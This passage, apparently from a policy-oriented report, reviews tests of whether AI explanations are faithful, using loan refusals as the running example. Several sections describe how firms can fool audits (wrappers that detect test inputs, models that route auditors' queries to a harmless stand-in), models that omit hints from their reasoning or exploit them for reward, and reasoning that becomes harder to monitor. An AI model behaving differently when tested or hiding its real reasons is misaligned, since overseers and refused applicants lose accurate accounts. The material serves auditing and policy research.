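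Sufficiency improved much less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews, because the original model was already 85.8% confident when given only the marked words. But requiring a good sufficiency score as well would not have detected the wrapper. With both scores added together, random marking with the wrapper scored 0.77 on film reviews, compared with 0.37 for the best method without it.

The wrapper recognised whole texts 99% of the time on average, so its mistakes can change a few ordinary decisions. F1 was unchanged on three collections and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other two. A bank might well accept that drop for a passing score. Training on masked texts, the fix that Hase and colleagues proposed, would not prevent this, because the bank could still attach a detector afterwards.

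An inspector could run a simple control by removing words she picks herself. Removing random words from film reviews barely affects an unmanipulated model, so a collapse in confidence would suggest that the model treats any damaged text as a test. But a wrapper that reacts only to the bank's own markings might not react to her deletions, and the control would then miss it. Hsia and colleagues did not test such a control.

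### EVAL-X and explanations in code

The wrapper works because the test queries the bank's own model. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed EVAL-X to detect a particular kind of empty explanation. EVAL-X queries a separate model instead.

Some systems first pick out a few words from a text and then classify the text from those words alone. If both parts train together, the part that picks the words can classify the text itself and signal the label through its selection. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a system that picks a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. The classifier can then recover every label from a single punctuation mark, but the mark that serves as the explanation contains no evidence for the label.

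EVAL-X trains a separate model on correctly labelled texts with random words hidden. The tester then shows this model only the words in the explanation and records how often it predicts the correct label. An explanation that is just a full stop gives the model little help, so its accuracy should drop well below the classifier's. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of 10% as detection, then found two ways to avoid detection on film reviews.

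One procedure marked the words that were most typical, in the training reviews, of the label the classifier had predicted. It used nothing about the classifier except its answer. With 10 marked words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. That was just inside the limit. With 100 words, it reached 92.4%. Only very short explanations scored low enough to be detected, with 61.5% for one word and 77.6% for five.

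The other way was to consult EVAL-X and pick any single word for which it returned the predicted label. EVAL-X's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. A firm that can't obtain the regulator's copy can train its own, because the method is simple and the firm has the training data. Hsia and colleagues had four such copies vote on which words to mark, and the resulting explanations stayed within the limit from 50 words upwards. Keeping the regulator's copy secret would therefore give only limited protection.

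This is a weaker objection to EVAL-X than the wrapper is to comprehensiveness. Jethani and colleagues wanted to know whether the words support the label, and words typical of positive reviews do support a positive label. But a refused applicant needs to know whether the model used the reasons she was given, and EVAL-X can't show that even if nobody games it.

### Changing the explanation itself

LIME and SHAP also run the model on altered inputs to produce their explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, had already shown that a firm can use this to control the explanation. They started with discriminatory models, such as one that rated defendants' risk of reoffending by race alone and one that judged loan applicants by gender alone. They then trained a detector to separate real cases from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate, and sent real cases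 to the discriminatory model and altered ones to a model that ignored race and gender.

LIME then ranked a harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. It no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants when the harmless model used one feature, and for 67% when it used two. Fooling SHAP also changed some real decisions, because the detector sometimes misclassified real cases as altered ones. The models built to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the discriminatory originals for 91% of defendants and 80% of loan applicants, while those built to fool LIME did so for all of them.

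A false explanation of this kind might score well on a deletion test. If the detector also flags the tester's inputs as altered, the harmless model will process them, and its output does depend on the feature that LIME identified.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the defendants' data, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2025 technique that draws LIME's comparison cases differently for auditors and for the people affected, so that the two groups receive different explanations. An auditor should therefore check the explanations that applicants received, as well as any that the bank generates for her.

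### What each defence needs to see

An auditor with very little access sees only a sample of decisions and the explanations that came with them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a simple rule that holds for cases similar to the one explained, such as "the bank refuses applicants with three missed payments and high debt". To check the rule, the auditor needs other applicants it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people the narrowest rule covers. If a rule covers one applicant in a million, a sample of 10,000 will almost never contain a second applicant it covers.

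Rules can be far narrower than that. In one mathematical example, any linear explanation for certain cases either misdescribes at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this limit is less than one case in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think checks can work for some rule-like explanations of data with few features. Even then, passing a check would show only that the rules match the decisions, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways.

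Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, also use recorded decisions but ignore the firm's explanations and compute their own. Their method fits a formula that predicts the model's past decisions from any subset of the features, and treats the most informative features as the most important. It never sends the model an altered input, so it can't trigger a detector that looks for them. In ten experiments based on the manipulation by Slack and colleagues, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of explanations, with one exception. The new method did so in more than 89% in every experiment. Rawal and colleagues point out that Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to test data and outputs but doesn't always let them run the model on new inputs.

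The method assumes that the bank hands over genuine records. Unlike a deletion test, it measures whether a feature predicts refusals, which can be true even if the model doesn't use that feature. Race might predict refusals, for example, if the model uses postcodes. The formula also gives two applicants with the same number of missed payments the same importance for that feature, even if missed payments decided one case and made no difference in the other. The method is therefore better suited to finding discrimination across many decisions than to checking the reasons given to one applicant.

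Other defences require permission to query the model. Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, because the two methods fail at different levels of detector accuracy. The combination held up better than either method alone, but only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector built for the combination.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, assume that the auditor can query the model and has collected real cases. They check how well each of the model's answers fits those for the most similar real cases. If answers to the explainer's altered inputs fit much worse than answers to real ones, the firm may be using two models. The auditor can also discard the suspicious answers before computing an explanation. In their experiments with LIME and SHAP, this exposed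 the hidden features. But Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, report a later manipulation that neither this detector nor access to the model's weights alone revealed.

These experiments all concern manipulated explanations, and none tests a defence against a wrapper like Hsia and colleagues', which changes the score without changing the explanation.

### Cheating and tuning

An examiner with the source code and training data could find a wrapper and check that the bank had implemented its explanation method properly. Bordt and colleagues argue that these checks still wouldn't make after-the-fact explanations suitable for disputes between a bank and its customers. Customers want explanations so that they can contest a decision or do better next time, and both uses require the explanation to be true. The bank's interests conflict with the customer's, and the examiner can't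 hold the bank to the true explanation, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision.

One kind of explanation describes a change, such as a higher income, that would have got an applicant the loan. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person. A law that defined the claim being tested would narrow the bank's choice of explanations, but the bank could still choose its model.

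The same freedom can lead an honest team to a higher score. Because results depend on the filler, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirms, a team can try five fillers and report the best result. Its score rises without its explanations improving, though it has hidden nothing from its model's users. Gaming in this sense doesn't require bad intent, and *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) formally defines gameability as a property of the metric. Hsia and colleagues even defend optimising for a score within the rules, since benchmarks exist to encourage it. Lowering the error rate in image recognition took real advances, but they object that comprehensiveness scores can rise without any.

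A law would have to treat cheating and tuning differently. A wrapper contains a component whose only purpose is to recognise tests, so a law can ban it and an inspector who has the code can look for it. Tuning leaves only a series of reasonable choices, so the remedy is to take those choices away from the bank, either by setting them in the standard or by letting the inspector make them after the bank submits its model.

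A bank that trains its model to get a high comprehensiveness score falls somewhere between the two. The model might learn to lose confidence whenever marked words are missing, as the wrapper does, although nobody wrote a detector or meant to deceive. A ban on deliberate cheating would not cover this, so the inspector would need a test that the bank had not trained for. Slack and colleagues' results suggest that this test should use a different method, not just different settings. Their manipulations worked just as well when they changed LIME's settings, but models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

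## Tests of the reasons a language model gives in words

A deletion test needs an explanation that marks or ranks parts of the input. A language model that assesses loan applications can instead explain a refusal in a sentence, such as "the applicant's debts are high for her income". The tester would have to decide which parts of the application that sentence refers to before deleting anything. The usual test for written reasons avoids that step by adding something to the input and checking whether the explanation reports its effect.

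### Insert a word and read the explanation

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. The tester asks the model for an answer and an explanation, inserts a word into the input, and asks again from scratch. If the answer changes, the inserted word made the difference, because nothing else changed. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. Suppose an applicant writes that she works as a carer. The tester inserts "freelance" before "carer", and the model switches from approving her application to refusing it. If the new explanation discusses only her debts, the explanation fails the test.

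*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, by Siegel, Heess and colleagues, reports a case in which testers gave a model a description of an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model assigned a 99.8% probability to "can't tell". When the testers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to "yes". Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish". Few people would have guessed that this word mattered, so testers have to run the model to find such words.

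The number of failures a tester finds depends on how she searches. Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model, an editor, to insert words likely to change the answer. On the worst combination of model and dataset, the editor found an insertion that exposed an unfaithful explanation for 46% of the inputs. When they also counted failures found with random words, the highest figure was 59%. Later studies choose the insertions differently. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each input. Siegel and colleagues take random adjectives and adverbs from a dictionary and keep the 5% that another language model rates as most natural. Two firms that both report a counterfactual test score could therefore have run different tests.

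Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it. An explanation that omits a word that decided the model's answer is unfaithful in at least that respect, but one that mentions the word may still be wrong about everything else. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, question whether such tests measure faithfulness. The tests compare some of a model's outputs with others, so they may show only that the model is consistent with itself.

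### Four scores from one experiment

For each insertion, the tester records whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Three quantities summarise the results:

- h is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention.
- f is the share of the other inserted words that the explanations mention.
- k is the number of words that changed the answer divided by the number that did not.

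Siegel and colleagues compare four scores that use these records. In the table, E is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise.

| Score | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test (CT) | h | 0 to 1 |
| Correlational counterfactual test (CCT) | correlation of E with the shift in the model's probabilities | −1 to 1 |
| phi-CCT | correlation of E with I, which equals √k (h − f) / √[(hk + f)((1 − h)k + 1 − f)] | −1 to 1 |
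| F-AUROC | area under the outer boundary of the points (f, h) for explanations of different lengths | 0.5 to 1 |

CT uses only the insertions that changed the model's answer. CCT, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses every insertion and measures how much each one shifted the probabilities of the possible answers. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities, which comes to 0.94 for "greyish". Companies that sell access to a model don't always disclose the probabilities, so phi-CCT records only whether the answer changed. This loses little information, since phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT across the study's models and settings. CT accounted for only 9%, so a good CT score is a poor predictor of how a model would do on the other two.

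To calculate F-AUROC, the tester asks for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no instruction about length. Longer explanations usually mention more of the words that mattered and more of those that did not. Each setting gives one point on a graph of h against f, and the score is the area under the outermost points. A model scores well if its explanations mention the words that mattered without mentioning the rest.

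### Repeating the whole input

A model can get a perfect CT score by copying its entire input as the explanation. The explanation then contains every inserted word, including every word that changed the answer, so h is 1. But an applicant who receives her own application back as the reason for her refusal does not learn why she was refused.

On phi-CCT the same trick earns nothing. Both h and f are 1, so h − f is zero. (The denominator is zero too, because something that never varies has no defined correlation, and the result counts as zero. If the model left out a few words at random, the formula would work normally and still give about zero.)

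Siegel and colleagues turn this into a general definition. A metric is α-gameable if some model can score α on it, even with unlimited test data, when there is no statistical relationship between which words its explanations mention and which words affected its answers. They prove four results:

- CT is 1-gameable on every dataset. The proof uses a model that answers at random and repeats its input.
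- CCT is at most 0-gameable, because the correlation between two unrelated quantities tends to zero as the data grow.
- phi-CCT is at most 0-gameable for the same reason.
- F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable. If mentions are unrelated to impact, h and f converge on the same value, so every point falls on the diagonal, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, the lowest score possible.

A law could sensibly rule out CT on this basis alone. The theorems are a weaker reason to adopt the other three, because they cover only explanations that carry no information about what mattered. They don't limit the score of an explanation that carries a little narrow information.

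### One explainer, three scores

A fixed pass mark on phi-CCT has another problem, which arises even without cheating. The rows below show an explainer tested with 2,000 insertions. It mentions 75% of the inserted words that change the answer and 20% of those that don't. Only the number of inserted words that change the answer varies between rows.

| Share of words that matter | Mattered and mentioned | Did not matter but mentioned | phi-CCT |
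|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 750 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.55 |
| A fifth | 300 of 400 | 320 of 1,600 | 0.48 |
| A twentieth | 75 of 100 | 380 of 1,900 | 0.29 |

In the top row, 79% of the words the explainer mentions really mattered. In the bottom row only 16% did, because harmless words are so common that even a low rate of false mentions produces more false mentions than true ones. With a pass mark of 0.5, the explainer passes in the top row and fails in the other two, although it treats each kind of word the same way in all three.

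Actual test results are closer to the bottom row of the table. Siegel and colleagues used three datasets. In one, the model picks the sentence that violates common sense, and only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model. At that rate, the explainer in the table would score 0.16.

The share of words that matter can also change which explainer ranks higher. Suppose a terser explainer mentions 40% of the words that mattered and 2% of the rest. It scores 0.47 against the first explainer's 0.55 when half the words matter, but 0.43 against 0.29 when a twentieth do. Siegel and colleagues likewise found that Qwen scored better on CCT and phi-CCT when they asked it to be concise. A bank could therefore raise its score by telling its model to write less, and applicants would get less detail.

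Prescribing the words to insert would only partly solve this, because the same word can change one model's answer but not another's. A bank whose model rarely reacts to stray adjectives would have a small k and a low score, and a bank with an erratic model would have an advantage. One remedy is to test on a balanced sample, in which half the insertions changed the answer and half did not. At a rate of 1.4%, a tester would need about 7,000 insertions to find 100 that changed the answer. This is feasible, since Siegel and colleagues needed an average of about 40 hours of computing on graphics processors for 20,000 insertions.

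F-AUROC also removes the dependence on k. A single point at h = 0.75 and f = 0.20 gives an area of 0.775 in all three rows. But F-AUROC measures a model's performance across several explanation lengths, while a refused applicant receives only one explanation. It would be easier to justify a rule that set a minimum for h and a maximum for f, and applied them to the explanations applicants actually get.

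All four scores share some weaknesses. The tester inserts one word at a time, so if the application already contains enough to justify a refusal, adding another equally good reason changes nothing. The test then treats that reason as irrelevant, and an explanation that mentions it lowers every score except CT. The test also detects mentions by searching for the word itself or a variant with the same stem, so it misses synonyms and counts "her freelance status is irrelevant" as a mention. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

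### Larger models score higher

Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families, the most recent from early 2025. They found that all the scores rise with a model's accuracy on the underlying task, and larger models score higher than smaller ones in the same family. F-AUROC follows accuracy most closely. If the pattern held generally, explanations would become more faithful as models improved, and a regulator could expect more of them to pass each year.

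Siegel and colleagues are cautious about that reading because their tasks test everyday common sense. A capable model probably solves such tasks much as people do, and it has learned to write explanations that people find convincing. Its explanations may then match its decisions only because people would explain the answer the same way the model reached it. In a loan model that uses postcode as a stand-in for race, however, the convincing explanation differs from the true one. Siegel and colleagues warn that tests on ordinary tasks could systematically overestimate faithfulness if models' explanations leave out reasons that people would object to.

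### Training a model on the score

In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues reported using the score as a training target in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs of the desired kind. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. They balanced the training data so that a model could not do well by always or never mentioning the inserted word.

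They trained separate models on two kinds of insertion, random words and statements of opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table gives phi-CCT scores on unseen questions from the training tasks and on two tasks not used in training.

| Model and insertion | Trained tasks, before | Trained tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
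| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains are large on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they depend on what was inserted. Models trained on random words scored 0.07 and 0.09 on new tasks, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so almost none of the improvement carried over. The gains from training on opinions carried over partly for Llama and fully for Qwen. The opinions came from a short list of templates about people such as friends, teachers and colleagues, which probably made them easier to recognise in a new setting.

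Learning to report one kind of influence did little for the other. Models trained on random words still scored only 0.06 and 0.07 when the testers inserted opinions into questions from the trained tasks. In the opposite direction, Llama rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Qwen did not improve. (The paper's text describes the 0.18 as transfer from random words to opinions, but its table of results has it the other way round.)

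If a bank knew that the inspector would insert random words into loan applications, it could train its model on such insertions. With a pass mark of 0.5, Llama would have gone from a clear failure to a pass on the tasks it was trained on, but would still have failed badly on anything new. The training took about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so cost would not deter anyone.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two shortcuts. The first was writing shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of mentioning a word that did not matter. Explanations did get shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word, and the researchers acknowledge that this may deprive human overseers of context. The second was copying large parts of the prompt whenever the inserted word had mattered, to ensure that the explanation mentioned it. The researchers measured how many of the words in each explanation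 also appeared in the prompt and found no significant increase.

Their printed examples include a problem that neither check would catch. One question was what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one option changed a trained model's answer to making sure the directions were accurate. The model's explanation was that Remy would carry on *without* worrying about accuracy or about organising the directions in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't attribute any influence to the word, but it still earned the full reward because it contains the word.

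The improvement on the trained tasks is also hard to interpret. Cheah and colleagues used the original model to label which words changed the answer, and did not update those labels as training changed the model. They say part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels, but they did not measure the drift or any loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained models to report whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this for the kind of insertion used in training, but their explanations still omitted the influence and sometimes stated that the inserted word had no effect.

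"Not trivially gameable" is thus a much weaker guarantee than "safe to optimise". The theorems exclude explanations that are unrelated to what mattered, but a firm under pressure to pass could do so without using one. It could attach a small program that removes each adjective and adverb from the application in turn, reruns the model, and lists the words whose removal changes the answer. If the model always answers the same input in the same way, this list would contain an inserted word exactly when that word mattered, and phi-CCT would be 1, the maximum. The list would be true, but it could omit the applicant's income, debts and missed payments without lowering the score, because the test never inserts nouns or numbers. Siegel and colleagues raise a similar worry about explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs. They also describe a worse possibility, in which a model learns to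 be faithful except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. The average score could then stay high while the explanations failed the applicants who most needed them.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, so researchers can test whether it does. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning of Claude models short or putting mistakes into it, and the effect on the answers varied widely from task to task. Most recent studies instead check whether the text mentions what changed the answer, as the counterfactual test does.

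The best-known figures come from a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, summarised in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledged, in their reasoning, a hint that had influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. Young ran a similar test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates are in effect CT scores, because they count only hints that influenced the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint it received would score 100%.

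Faithfulness scores also depend on the classifier used. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. A search for fixed phrases classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a single judge, classified 69.7% as faithful. The gap between the panel method and Claude was widest for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, at 97.3% and 53.9%. The two disagreed on 885 of those cases, and in 883 of them only the panel method classified the reasoning as faithful.

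Differences this lopsided are not random error, and Young attributes them to the classifiers' different standards. The phrase search looked for any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. If the law required a score of 80%, seven of the 12 models would pass under the panel method, three under Claude, and two under both. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. Two laboratories using the same transcripts could therefore disagree about whether six of the 12 models pass. A legal standard would have to specify the judging model, its version and its exact instructions.

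A legal test would also have to specify which text counts. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found that models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers. A refused applicant would normally see only the final answer, and some companies release a summary of the reasoning instead of the original.

Faithful reasoning would not by itself let an inspector catch bad decisions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three language models another model's analyses of software vulnerabilities, along with the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. The jury graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. In a second experiment, a monitor reliably identified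 answers that a hint had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer, so it was unclear whether the reasoning had helped.

Inspection may not get easier over time either. Siegel and colleagues found that explanations of common-sense answers improved with scale, but an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

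## Simulatability studies with people

The tests described so far compare explanations with a model's inputs and outputs, without involving people. But a refused applicant wants to learn from her explanation, for example, whether the bank would accept her if she cleared a debt. Simulatability studies test whether explanations help people make such predictions. The score is the increase in correct predictions when participants have explanations.

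### Forward and counterfactual prediction

In forward prediction, participants see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual prediction, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. For example, a loan officer might learn that the model rejected an applicant with two missed payments, then predict its decision if the applicant had missed none. Counterfactual prediction is closer to what the applicant needs to know before reapplying.

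The gain means nothing if the explanation gives away the answer. LIME's explanations include the confidence score they are explaining, so people can read the decision from them. Written reasons give it away too, since "three missed payments" is plainly a reason for refusing. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) prevent this in their forward test by explaining one set of inputs and asking people to predict the model's outputs for another. In their counterfactual test, the explanation covers only the original input, and half of the alterations leave the output unchanged. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) likewise show people explanations during training and withhold them during the test.

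Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation. If the model is usually right, participants can predict its output by working out the right answer themselves, so Hase and Bansal use equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. They test each person twice on the same items, first without explanations and then with them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. Colin and colleagues avoid that problem by assigning each person to only one condition. They also give one group a sham explanation, a map of the eye-catching parts of a picture made without using the classifier, in case any extra material makes people pay more attention.

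### Small and uneven gains

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, who tried to predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews or estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8), but by only 1 point on reviews. A method that points to a similar stored example raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±8.6) but did not improve forward prediction.

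These were the only two statistically significant results among 20 comparisons of five explanation methods. At the 5% level, an average of one in 20 would be significant even if no explanation helped anyone. The margins of error are wide, so the other methods may also have helped without the study detecting it.

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 people recruited online and heat maps over pictures as explanations. One classifier told huskies from wolves by using the background, such as snow. In the last of three sessions, people trained without explanations predicted its answers correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those trained with the best method. The gain was smaller for a classifier of leaves, with last-session scores of 78.6% without explanations and 86.3% with the best method. No method helped with a classifier that often confused two species of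 fox. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because heat maps show which part of a picture the classifier used but not what it detected there, so highlighting the ears doesn't help when both species have similar ears.

They also compared these results with deletion scores and found that methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. Lawmakers who set a pass mark on a deletion test could not assume that explanations above it would help anyone.

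More practice with the model doesn't necessarily help either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts during training and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. Their accuracy stayed only slightly above chance, with or without explanations. This was true even for linear models, which many researchers consider readable without help.

A simpler model seems easier to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. In the two experiments that tested prediction, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices most accurately. Those who saw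 the eight-feature formula did worst, behind people who saw no formula.

### Language models that explain themselves

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (January 2026) tested whether a language model's own explanations help people predict its behavior. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models frequently. The model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

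Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 said no. The follow-up was whether they could if they were modified to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. In the Oscars example, the explanation mentioned the different shapes and weights. The study used seven methods of writing follow-up questions, with 100 predictions per method in each phase.

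| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Swapping a key term for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
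| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth describe the overall rise of two points as a measurable gain but report no significance test. If the 700 predictions in each phase are treated as independent, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the result is compatible with no gain. Confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

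How the follow-up questions were written affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, so a bank that could choose the test questions could largely determine its baseline accuracy.

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, and about 30 for the weaker one, GPT-3.5. These gains are not comparable with the two-point gain for people, because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. On one set of questions, explanations raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 32.9% to 56.3%, mostly because it declined to guess less often. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The judges' predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the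 time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

### What a correct prediction shows

People can learn to predict a model without understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people did a task where general knowledge didn't help. They saw a jagged line with one stretch highlighted and predicted whether a simulated AI would label the line A or B. The label was A if the part that mattered had a peak, and B if it had a valley. The highlighting showed where to look but didn't reveal the label. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it only partly covered the right stretch.

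| Overlap with the right stretch | Average correct (chance is 50%) | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With perfect explanations, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test items right. Only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have grasped the rule without being able to put it into words, but a regulator who wants people to understand decisions can't take good predictions as proof. (Every group had explanations of some kind, so the study can't say how much they helped compared with none.)

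Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about helpful but unfaithful explanations also applies to simulatability studies. If a model refuses applicants because of their postcode, and people in those postcodes also tend to have missed payments, a bank's explanation that cites the missed payments would score well on simulatability.

People may also misread an explanation that comes from the model's own working. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from the reasoning that two models wrote for school maths problems, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people, all with degrees, to pick which of four sentences had caused a change. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem, the later sentence stated that each sprint was 60 metres. Deleting an earlier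 sentence that gave this distance made no difference, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. Neither education nor experience with AI improved people's scores.

Spotting a model's mistakes is a different skill. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a warning that the apartment was unusual, the difference disappeared. People also didn't follow the easily predicted two-feature model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. A law meant to ensure that loan officers catch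 bad refusals should therefore require testing them on that task.

People are unreliable judges of whether an explanation helped them, though asking them is easier than testing them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they would answer correctly. Baer and colleagues found that 37% of the group with 55% overlap agreed they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 participants were likewise better at finding errors with a plainer format than with the one they preferred. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that language-model explanations of charts and heat maps raised understanding by 0.35 on a five-point scale, but participants were rating their own understanding.

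### Whose predictions count

A law would have to specify who makes the predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator examining a refused loan, an engineer debugging a model and a manager using one may need different things. The studies above mostly tested students and online survey participants, and none recruited working loan officers or people who had been refused loans. Hase and Bansal required participants to have taken a course in computer science or statistics because some of the explanations involved conditional probabilities, so LIME's gain of 11 points may not carry over to ordinary borrowers. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

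The choice of participants also changes how hard the test is. Suppose experienced loan officers can already predict 85% of the model's decisions without explanations, and consumers can predict 60%. A perfect explanation could then add at most 15 percentage points for the officers and 40 for the consumers. If the test required a gain of 10 points, the officers would need two thirds of their possible gain to pass, while the consumers would need a quarter of theirs. If it instead required a minimum accuracy, such as 80%, the officers would pass without explanations.

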